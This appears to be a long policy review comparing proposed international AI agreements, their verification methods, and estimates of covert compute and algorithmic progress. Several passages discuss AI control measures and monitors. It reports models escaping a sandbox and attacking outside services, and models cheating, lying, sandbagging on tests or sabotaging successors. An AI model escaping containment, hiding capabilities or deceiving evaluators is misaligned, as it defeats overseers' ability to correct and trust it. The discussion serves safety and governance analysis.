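Around 2035, AI in the story matches the best human experts at almost every task, and governments almost entirely stop making it more capable. Companies still run up to billions of copies, many of which work on alignment. Alexander says this stage would last about ten years, although the dates in the story leave only five.

The research goes well. By 2037 people can reliably tell whether an AI or a person is lying, which also makes it harder for governments to cheat on the agreement. By 2038 engineers can put goals into an AI by directly editing its weights, which nobody can do today.

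In the story, once people are very sure in 2040 that AI systems are aligned, governments give those systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI can refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story. Once aligned AI had removed the dangers of waiting, he would wait until 2100 if the AI systems needed that long to be sure.

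The handover is meant to solve the problem that governments might break their word, but it replaces those governments with AI systems that people could presumably no longer overrule. If the alignment research contained a serious mistake, people might discover it only after they had given up the power to correct it.

### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo gives the plan a 5 to 20% chance of adoption, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview summary for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if governments adopt it. His adoption estimate is not very stable, as he had already revised an earlier one by the time of his Lawfare interview.

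If the deal were adopted, the outcome would depend on when it started and how well people ran it. At present, the authors worry most that governments and companies would make poor decisions while the plan was in force, such as approving a weak safety case or raising the ceiling too soon. That worry is also the main reason for making the research public.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. If most of the catastrophes Kokotajlo has in mind would kill everyone, Plan A fails that test on his own estimate. He could reply that every available option fails it and that governments should choose the least risky one, but he would then have to show that Plan A is less dangerous than a long halt.

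### Plan S

The authors do discuss a long halt, called Plan S, in which governments would stop nearly all AI research for an unspecified time. Every major country would ban the work, and computer scientists would come to see it as taboo, much as biologists see human cloning. The authors expect this to slow progress at least tenfold. The reviewer quoted above doubts that a ban and a taboo would be enough. He thinks a slowdown that large would require intrusive surveillance, and that people would argue far more about what counted as forbidden research than they do about cloning.

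The authors rank Plan S a close second to Plan A, and one of them told a critic in the comments under the announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A". They think a halt would slow some of the more promising safety research, and that without growth governments would have less reason to keep to the deal. Hidden chips would also matter more. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little while legal developers had billions, but it might give a country a real advantage after everyone else had stopped.

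Another question is what people would do with the extra time. One commenter suggested making people more intelligent, perhaps through genetics or brain implants, and leaving the problem to wiser successors. The author who replied thought this was one of several ways the world might become better prepared, along with better public debate and reliable lie detectors. But the author added that a change reaching most of the population would take at least 30 years, and that some of the more intelligent people might build superintelligence sooner.

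The commenter suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is, and that seems right. The commenter suggested that people may be as far from solving it as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, five years of work by expert-level AI is unlikely to be enough, and a long wait makes sense. If alignment mainly needs more time and labour, Plan A provides a great deal of both. The reasons given for ranking Plan S second concern how well a deal would hold, so they do little to settle that disagreement.

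### Using AI that nobody fully trusts

MIRI's main objection to a plan like this is that any AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to rely on. Alexander calls this a "bootstraps problem" and gives two answers.

His first answer is that AI at the level of top human experts may not be very misaligned. Today's models sometimes misbehave, but people still get useful work from them. He expects the problem to grow as AI becomes better at scheming and has more chances to act on its own, but expert-level AI might still not be completely hostile.

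But the plan does not depend on that. It relies mainly on control, which means keeping AI systems where they can do little harm even if they try. They would work in data centres where guards searched everyone entering or leaving. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would regularly attack their own security, and would deliberately create misaligned models under extreme precautions to see what they could do. If an AI tried to escape anyway, people would be ready to bargain with it. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops at expert level.

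Bargaining with AIs looks like a weak safeguard. The reviewer doubts that an AI of 2035 would keep its word, or last long enough in one form for a promise to mean anything. The other measures are more convincing, at least against escape. The plan would allow AI about as capable as a human expert, and a human expert locked in a well-guarded building usually stays there. However, the plan would require guarding billions of these AIs at once.

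Control does less to prevent bad research. An AI could recommend an alignment method with a hidden flaw without escaping or breaking any rule. People could check a mathematical proof, but they could not safely test whether a training method would work on a superintelligence, because that would mean building one. The plan is to begin with work that people can check, use it to make the AI systems more trustworthy, and only then rely on those systems for work that people can't check.

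Lie detection would help a great deal here, but in the story it becomes reliable two years after AI reaches expert level. The reviewer gives it about a 70% chance of arriving in time. He also worries about AI systems that sincerely but wrongly believe they share human aims, and no lie detector would catch those.

Some critics reject the approach because they think the useful safety research is mostly theoretical. One commenter wanted as few chips in the world as possible, because the big companies need them and researchers such as those at MIRI barely do. He or she put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the companies carried on as they had. On this view, Plan A would mostly help the companies rather than the researchers doing the useful work.

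The dispute is about whether AI can be strong enough to help with alignment while still weak enough to control. Current models are useful to researchers and people can still switch them off, which suggests that this is possible for easier work. Nobody has evidence about AI that equals the best human experts. Plan A would let people approach that level gradually, publish what they found, and stop early if control began to fail. This is an advantage over the present race, but it depends on two governments being willing to stop just as the benefits were becoming very large.

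### Whether the plan fixes too much in advance

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, thinks Plan A gives governments too much power and fixes too much in advance, when nobody knows how AI will develop. He thinks it would be better to deal with problems as they appear.

The authors answer that transparency would give policymakers more room to adjust the rules, because they could see what was happening. They also argue that governments already have powers comparable to those in their proposal. They say Krier misrepresents their views in places, for instance on who would receive the economic benefits of AI and on whether they want a central planner.

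One reader of the exchange agreed that Krier had misrepresented some of their views, but thought that other points were honest disagreements. The reader noted that making AI companies publish their research is a very large change, even if it leaves policymakers freer afterwards. It is also hard to undo, because governments could not make a published method secret again, though they could raise or lower the ceiling on capability each year.

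Krier's complaint is therefore strongest against the transparency rule and weaker against the timetable, which the authors do not treat as binding. They say they are especially unsure how the United States should govern AI under the plan, and have invited others to write competing scenarios. Waiting is also risky, because if an intelligence explosion took only months, governments would have little time to design inspections once they saw the need for them. Krier could accept that and still favour a smaller agreement that forbids a few dangerous steps and leaves the rest open.

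## Agreements that forbid only the most dangerous steps

A narrower agreement would let developers keep training larger models. It would forbid one named step, or forbid nothing until a danger sign appeared. Some supporters would halt training when AI comes close to escaping human control, while others would keep AI systems from taking over AI research or ban particular capabilities and uses.

### A halt that waits for a danger sign

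The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an article for Time in late 2024. The United States, China and any other members would promise to halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to loss of control, the point where people can no longer correct or stop it. The idea comes from "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government promises in advance what it will do if tests find a particular dangerous capability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments earlier that year.

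Until the danger sign appeared, companies could carry on as before. Even during a halt, they could build narrow systems for jobs such as climate modelling or finding medicines. They could also develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% a year, which the Observatory describes as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

Government AI safety institutes in the United States, China, Britain and elsewhere would decide when AI had come too close. The Observatory chose them because they know how to test models and do not belong to the AI companies. But in Time it gave no rule for cases where the American institute sees danger and the Chinese one does not.

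The exemption for safe general AI is much stricter than it looks. A risk of 0.002% a year is one in 50,000. An engineer relying on experience alone would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, added up over many systems, to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence. Reactor engineers can avoid this by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has similar figures for an AI system's goals. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation from the AI Futures Project, gives an example limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Over a year, that is about 6,000 times higher than the treaty's limit, and the group thinks companies might find even that extremely difficult to meet. So although the treaty is narrow before the halt is triggered, the halt would probably stop nearly all training of frontier general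 models.

### Keeping AI out of AI research

The dangerous step people name most often is automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). In September, three civil society groups went further in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

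The AI Futures Project offers more exact rules, which it wrote for the United States but thinks are also promising for an international deal. The strictest version would ban companies from using AI for AI research. Since models already write most of the code, this would change almost every engineer's work.

The group prefers a milder rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train larger models and sell them immediately. Auditors would check how each company was using its newest models internally and decide whether that counted as AI research.

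If an intelligence explosion needs five rounds, with each new model helping to build the next, a nine-month wait in each round would make it last at least 45 months, however fast the models work. With the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests, it would last at least 10 to 15 months. Capability would still rise during each wait, because people and older models would keep working.

This rule does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. People who expect AI to add little to AI research should not mind much if companies have to use last year's models for it. The rule would also keep the newest model out of its successor's training for a while, which would give the newest model less chance to sabotage the work or pass on its own goals.

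The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would make the limits conditional. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it reasons to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how far automation will go could still agree on a threshold, since those who think nobody will reach it would give up little. But it leaves the thresholds to later analysis and accepts that AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

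Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an even narrower rule that would bar the company with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier AI work. A company could probably avoid the rule by keeping its best model out of the rankings.

### Red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer or user may cross, whatever the benefits. Everything short of it remains legal. The limit can apply to a use, such as letting AI order a nuclear launch, or to a capability, such as an AI's ability to copy itself onto other people's computers without permission.

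More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The signatories want governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but that supporters would find it hard to get governments to act.

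Bans on uses do little to prevent superintelligence. They restrict what people do with a system, whereas the main worry about a superintelligence is what it would do by itself. A ban on a capability does more, but developers may discover that a model has that capability only after training it, so the agreement needs rules for what they must do then.

Governments have not gone far on that last point. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they suggested that the UN consider a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such a meeting might lead to a halt, but the developer could keep training during the talks. Mark Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute,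 responded to the declaration by calling for immediate limits on companies in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026).

### The case for a narrow mandate

Supporters of narrow agreements argue that states are more likely to accept a new authority if it is allowed to do only one thing. A government that fears foreign interference in its whole technology industry might still let inspectors look for one kind of research. A narrow mandate also makes abuse easier to notice, because it is clear when inspectors start asking about something else.

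They add that states can agree on an aim before they settle the rules. Countries usually begin trade talks because they all want more trade, and only later argue about which industries to protect. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed eliminating nuclear weapons but could not agree how. They later signed separate treaties on parts of the problem, such as testing and the spread of weapons. Governments had more trouble with the pandemic treaty they began discussing in 2021 because they had never agreed what it was for. They ended up with mostly general promises. On this view, negotiators on AI can start from the aim that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe, and governments can change the rules if someone finds a way round them.

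This is a good argument for starting talks early, but a weaker one for signing a conditional agreement whose condition is vague, because the condition is most of what such an agreement contains. The United States and China have already left a key term vague in one agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but The Tribune points out that they have no shared definition of an incident. The nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

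The two parts of the argument also conflict. If governments can rewrite the rules whenever someone finds a loophole, the mandate will grow, and states that signed because it was narrow may object.

### Whether anyone would recognise the danger sign

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models when several copies worked together to break out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. IFP notes that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

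It isn't clear whether this would have triggered the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The models escaped the people testing them, which sounds like loss of control, but they did not threaten human control in general. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, discusses the case in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks the attack developed almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the models did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. Two competent institutes could look at the same records and disagree about whether to stop training.

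In that case everyone could see that something had gone wrong, but a test can also fail without anyone noticing. Christiano says current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is therefore weak evidence of safety if the model has a reason to score low.

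Companies might also train models to do badly on tests to avoid tighter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for evidence of it. That seems reasonable for deception by a company, which would leave records. It is less reassuring if a model hides its abilities without being told to.

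Experts disagree about whether AI progress has recently sped up. IFP reports that Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a treaty required a halt once AI began to speed up AI progress, each government could cite whichever measurements supported what it wanted to do.

Limits on computing power avoid some of these arguments, because inspectors can calculate how much compute a training run used. But such limits go out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several proposals, including one by Bilge that would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 used about 20 times that much. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk. Their limit cannot go out of date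 in the same way, but someone would have to measure the risk to enforce it.

### Telling the forbidden step from ordinary work

A ban on fully automated AI research would be easy to evade if it applied only when no people were involved. A company could obey it by keeping a few people in the process and still have most of an intelligence explosion. If AI did 90% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research could go up to ten times faster. If people did only 1%, it could go up to 100 times faster, unless a shortage of chips held it back. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which AI performs over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

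The nine-month rule is better here because auditors can check a model's age. They would still have to decide which work counts as AI research. A model that repairs the software that prepares a company's data may be improving a product or helping to train the next model, and often both. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. It is much less hopeful that regulators could separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable, since most projects involve both.

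It would stop trying to separate them and instead require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, for safety research and publish nearly all of the results. As under Plan A, a company that used this research to improve its models would also help its competitors. At least another 70% of their computing power would go to running models for outside customers, leaving about 5% for private research and training. Auditors could check these shares more easily than the purpose of each experiment. However, the group expects fixed shares to cause most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety.

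An agreement would also have to cover a model's outside users. Under the nine-month rule, the public might get a new model before its developer could use it for research. If the rule applied only to the largest companies, a smaller one could rent the model and do the research first.

### Stopping close to the edge

One reader of the Observatory's proposal asked whether it meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The Observatory answered that powerful states, once they had signed, would have a strong interest in checking each other. They would, but they would also need the equipment to do it. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one to two years. If the warning sign came six months before the danger, governments that had waited for it would not have time to install the equipment.

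Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, expect a disaster to make the American and Chinese leaders negotiate a stop. But Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China had complied. The two governments could begin with a crude stop, like the one in Plan A, that might hold for a few months.

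Other developers would also be close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind the American leaders. By the time one model triggered a halt, several companies would probably have legal models just below the threshold, and some might have published the weights.

Better methods would then reduce the compute needed for the last step. Suppose that step takes 100,000 chips on the day of the halt, and the compute it needs falls to a third of its previous level each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. It would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 400 after five. A halt that started late would have to become stricter every year, and governments would soon need the restrictions on research and small clusters they had hoped to avoid.

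Promises to stop can also weaken as the time to keep them gets closer. Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. A treaty would address that excuse by binding the competitors too. Governments would still be tempted to decide that the dangerous step was a little further off, because halting would mean giving up the most just when AI was becoming most useful.

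For reasons like these, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later.

### What a narrow agreement would need

A well-audited limit on automated research could block an intelligence explosion, the quickest route to superintelligence. It would not stop people from getting there more slowly, with larger training runs and methods found without automated research. A red line could prevent a particular use of AI. The conditional treaty could in principle stop the last training runs before superintelligence, but only if inspectors were ready and the institutes recognised the danger in time.

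Governments would therefore need to find and monitor the large clusters before any danger sign appeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of preparation a "Compute Pause Button". Some of the work doesn't require a treaty. IFP wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. It also wants the testing centre and industry to have a data centre built that outsiders could fully verify.

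The agreement would also need a way to act when the institutes disagree or are unsure. One option is to let any major institute order a short stop on its own, much as the director-general in MIRI's draft can change a limit for thirty days. Another is to set a compute limit as a backstop, above which training stops unless the institutes agree that it is safe. Members would have to stop companies from publishing the weights of models just below the line.

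With these additions, a narrow agreement would still let people have much more AI than MIRI's, at least until the halt. But it would save governments much less on inspection, since they would need most of the same monitoring from the start.

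## How superintelligence could still be built under an agreement

Even if the United States and China signed one of these agreements and neither openly broke it, someone could still build superintelligence by finding better methods that work on permitted hardware, running a project in secret, or working in a country that never joined.

### Better methods on permitted hardware

Better methods weaken a fixed compute limit every year by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a run at the limit would match their capability after ln 500 ÷ ln r years.

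Estimates of r differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) fits a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023, treating better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more training data. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell to a third each year, a threefold gain. An Epoch AI paper puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that needed the least training compute for their capability, and gets a gain of between 16 and 60 times a year.

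| Yearly gain | Source | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches the largest of 2025 | Years until it matches a run 100 times larger | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 6× | Epoch AI | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 16× | MIRI, low estimate | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 60× | MIRI, high estimate | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Matching the models of 2025 would not be a catastrophe, since people already use them every day, so the fourth column matters more. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but if it took 100 times as much as the largest run of 2025, a fixed limit would protect people for about ten years at the slowest rate and less than three at the fastest.

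The last column concerns the small clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues point out that the size at which a cluster needs monitoring shrinks as fast as methods improve. If that continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

The two highest rates are probably a poor guide to how fast anyone could reach superintelligence, because they measure how few resources developers need to reach a level somebody else has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a new model on a better model's answers (distillation). Critics of the MIRI estimate add that newer models may have seen the test questions in training, or that developers may have tuned them to do well on popular tests. Many newer models also reason at length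 before answering, so they use less compute in training but more when they run. The estimate's author defended counting that as progress. He has a point when an agreement mainly limits training, because developers could get round the limit by shifting compute from training to running models.

Under a halt, people would still have the existing models to copy, so a legal training run might catch up with the models of 2025 quite quickly. After that, there would be nothing better to copy, and progress would probably slow.

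The lower rates have more support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates: Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves every eight months (2.8 times a year), Amodei guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about 3 from prices. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

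### Why progress could be slower under an agreement

All these rates come from years when companies were buying more chips and researchers could use them as they liked, and a halt would end both. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past improvements would not have happened if the price of compute had not fallen, because researchers found them by trial and error and could not have afforded as many experiments.

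Some methods also help only in very large training runs. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion thread estimated that these methods account for about 90% of algorithmic progress. If a 10²⁴ limit removed 90% of each year's proportional gain, every period in the table would be ten times as long. Legal runs would then match the largest run of 2025 after 57 years at the slowest rate of progress, and after 15 years at the fastest.

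That is too hopeful, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is still substantial. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵, so nearly all the models in Ho and colleagues' data were much closer to the proposed limit than to today's largest runs. Much of the progress they measured happened at about the scale that MIRI would still allow. The AI Futures Project treats this as an open question, and its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for research on how far a limit on large experiments would slow the search for better methods.

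Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban on publishing new algorithms would not prevent most of it. Inspectors under MIRI's proposed agreement would at least see the data for every run above 10²² FLOP.

Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If methods improved steadily, the Technical Body in MIRI's draft could lower the limit each year, but a jump might leave it no time to react.

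A very different kind of AI might need far less compute. One commenter assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. At that rate, a person's first 25 years of learning take about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is less than MIRI's limit. Estimates for the brain are very rough, and this one excludes the evolution that produced much of the brain's design. Still, the comparison suggests that human-level learning is physically possible with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

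Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects the decisive discovery to come from people who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Tens of thousands of people or groups might then be able to train a superintelligence. One of Plan A's authors replied to a similar worry that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. That is more reassuring about the next few years than about an agreement meant to last for decades.

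### How the agreements would cope with better methods

A halt has to hold back research for a very long time. To keep legal training runs below the largest run of 2025, governments would have to hold the yearly gain from research to about 90% for a ten-year halt, or 23% for a thirty-year halt. The slowest estimate in the table is 200% a year. Lowering the limit on legal runs would help, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

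MIRI's plan for checking compliance with the research ban depends on few people being able to break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitor. This might work well for today's famous researchers, but it would be harder to apply to people who learn the subject later, and after thirty years they would make up most of the field.

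Plan A allows more powerful models from the start, which leaves less margin for an unexpected advance, but its regulators would be monitoring the most powerful legal models and could stop a training run that did better than expected. They would, however, have to judge a great many methods. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing, with a lenient regulator's approval, a dataset that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. By then the American agency is busy with complaints about biased European models and data centres that harm fish. Real regulators often have this kind of trouble.

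Another reader doubted that millions of AIs as good as the best human experts could work for years without one of them producing a superintelligence. One of Plan A's authors asked who would produce it, since anyone doing AI research on legal chips would have to do it in public and under supervision. The reader replied that no rules could control so many brilliant minds. The author's answer is sufficient if the controls work, so the two disagree about whether they will. Another weakness of Plan A is that once companies publish a method, outsiders can try it on older models whose weights anyone can download.

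A conditional halt would not limit methods or chips until its danger sign appeared. Better methods would be one of the usual ways developers approached the danger. Once the sign had appeared, the gains in the table would start from a much higher level of capability. The nine-month rule on AI research would slow progress from methods that AI systems find, but people could keep looking for others.

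### How inspectors would look for a covert project

A covert project needs chips, electricity, a building and skilled people, and inspectors have different ways of finding each. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods in three groups. Some, such as satellites, can be used by a country on its own, others require a government to admit inspectors, and the rest depend on agreed features of the hardware.

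Inspectors would begin by counting chips. If they know how many the factories have made, they can subtract those in declared data centres and those that have broken or been scrapped, and any large remainder needs an explanation. Scher and colleagues insist on counting old chips as well as new ones. Old chips will soon be a small share of the total, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's supply.

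Next, inspectors would check that the declared chips are doing the work their operator declared. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that record the data passing between machines. The operator would commit to a record of its work in advance. Inspectors would then pick entries at random, repeat those computations on isolated machines and compare the results. They could use this to tell training from ordinary use, or to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models.

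Inspectors can detect forbidden work by checking a small random sample of records. Suppose 1% of the entries in a complete record describe forbidden work. If inspectors check 500 entries at random, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The sample doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre, so inspection would not have to slow honest operators much.

To find undeclared sites, intelligence agencies would have to compare satellite pictures, electricity use, purchases and intercepted messages with what a government had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar for nuclear material, comparing a state's reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources.

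People can reveal things that no machine records. MIRI's draft provides for auditors inside selected organisations, interviews with researchers, and asylum for people who report violations. Interviews are most useful when officials already have a lead, such as missing chips or a well-known researcher who has stopped publishing. A whistleblower can tell officials which building to visit, and they can check the claim with a challenge inspection.

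The methods are stronger together because a mistake in one doesn't necessarily affect the others. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a project, the project would escape all three one time in eight. In practice the methods aren't fully independent, since a small project would be harder for all of them to find.

They also depend on the people who interpret the evidence. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. An official who wants the deal to survive may prefer to call it an error.

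### Which methods exist today

Governments could start with verification methods that need no new technology. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things inspectors can check now or in the near future, including how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether the developer uses it for training.

| Method | What it would find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
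| Factory and sales records | Missing chips | The records exist, but governments would need access |
| Satellites, power data and spying | Undeclared sites | In use for other purposes |
| Visits to data centres | Undeclared chips and some forbidden uses | Possible as soon as governments admit inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Secret research and hidden sites | Possible now, though protecting witnesses from their own government is difficult |
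| Taps on a data centre's outside connections | What enters and leaves | Probably feasible, but not in routine use for treaties |
| Taps between the chips | Whether the chips are training a model | Needs more development and a gradual introduction |
| Security features built into chips | Where chips are and what they run | Simple versions are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
| Reliable lie detection and AI auditors that protect secrets | Concealment by officials or companies | Not available |

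Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps inside the data centre are harder because far more data passes between the chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first round of equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Big technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so they could easily afford this.

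Time is a more serious problem, because the equipment that would let governments inspect each other's chips without learning commercial or military secrets is the least ready. Until it is ready, inspectors would need more visits and closer access, which governments find intrusive. Those inspections could be enough to enforce a complete stop, but to enforce Plan A's ceiling on capability, inspectors would also need to know what models a data centre was training and how capable they were.

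Research is even harder to check. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, describes a more limited system that METR is developing, in which outside auditors work inside AI companies. This could help a great deal with companies that agree to it, but it was not designed to find a laboratory that a government has hidden.

### How far a covert project could get

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimate of how much AI compute China could hide. In Plan A, there are about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. Assuming China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, the group expects it to hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting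 for the chance that they are found later.

One of the authors told a reader that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The author estimated a roughly 10% chance that the project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by then.

The 10% depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for a thirtieth of the compute, the explosion would take about 14 times as long. This slowdown is why a covert project would need more than ten years for work that the companies would have finished in about one, which another reader had asked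 about. If the work starts in 2030 and takes 14 years, it finishes in 2044, about the date the reader had inferred from the scenario.

Across the interval, the same calculation gives anywhere from 6 to 22 years. A six-year project would finish in 2036, well before Plan A's governments expect to be ready for superintelligence. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade", which fits the central estimate but not the low end of the range.

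Much also depends on whether governments can hold back better methods as planned, because leaked methods would speed the project up. The group also expects monitoring to stop the project from using legally permitted expert-level AIs for its research, and campus security to stop it from stealing their weights. It hopes that by the late 2030s, lie detectors and better auditing would expose almost any secret project. If those inventions came late, the odds would get worse. The group says that its members had different intuitions about all this and are still very unsure.

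The estimate also covers only a Chinese project, because the story assumes that the United States is honest, which Beijing would not assume. If an American project had the same 10% chance of success and the two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one project succeeded would be 19%.

Recent smuggling gives some evidence about how well outsiders can count chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI thinks the true number is probably higher because much smuggling goes unnoticed.

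This does not show that China could hide the same number from inspectors. The smugglers had to avoid American officials, whereas under an agreement China would have to declare the chips and let foreigners visit them. Most large clusters are also easy to see. But the range is 1.3 million chips wide, nearly as many as Plan A's covert project would have. Outsiders can't yet count China's chips accurately enough to notice if that many went missing, so inspectors would need good access to Chinese records from the start.

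An early halt would leave far fewer AI chips to hide. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had hidden 1.5% of them, the share that Plan A expects to go untracked, it would have had 30,000. Running at half their top speed, those would need just over a year to repeat the largest training run of 2025, while the 1.5 million hidden in Plan A would need eight days at the same speed.

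However, a halt would have to last longer, and a covert project would not need to be fast if nobody else was advancing AI. An early halt still looks safer from covert projects than Plan A over five or ten years, but it may not be over thirty years unless detection improves a great deal.

A conditional agreement does worse than either if governments wait for the danger sign before counting chips, because by then a country could have built up an undeclared stock without breaking any rule.

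### Countries that stay outside

MIRI accepts that one reckless country could undo everyone else's caution. But it claims in a post that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing would still be enough to deter most illegal projects, detect the rest, and disrupt them if necessary.

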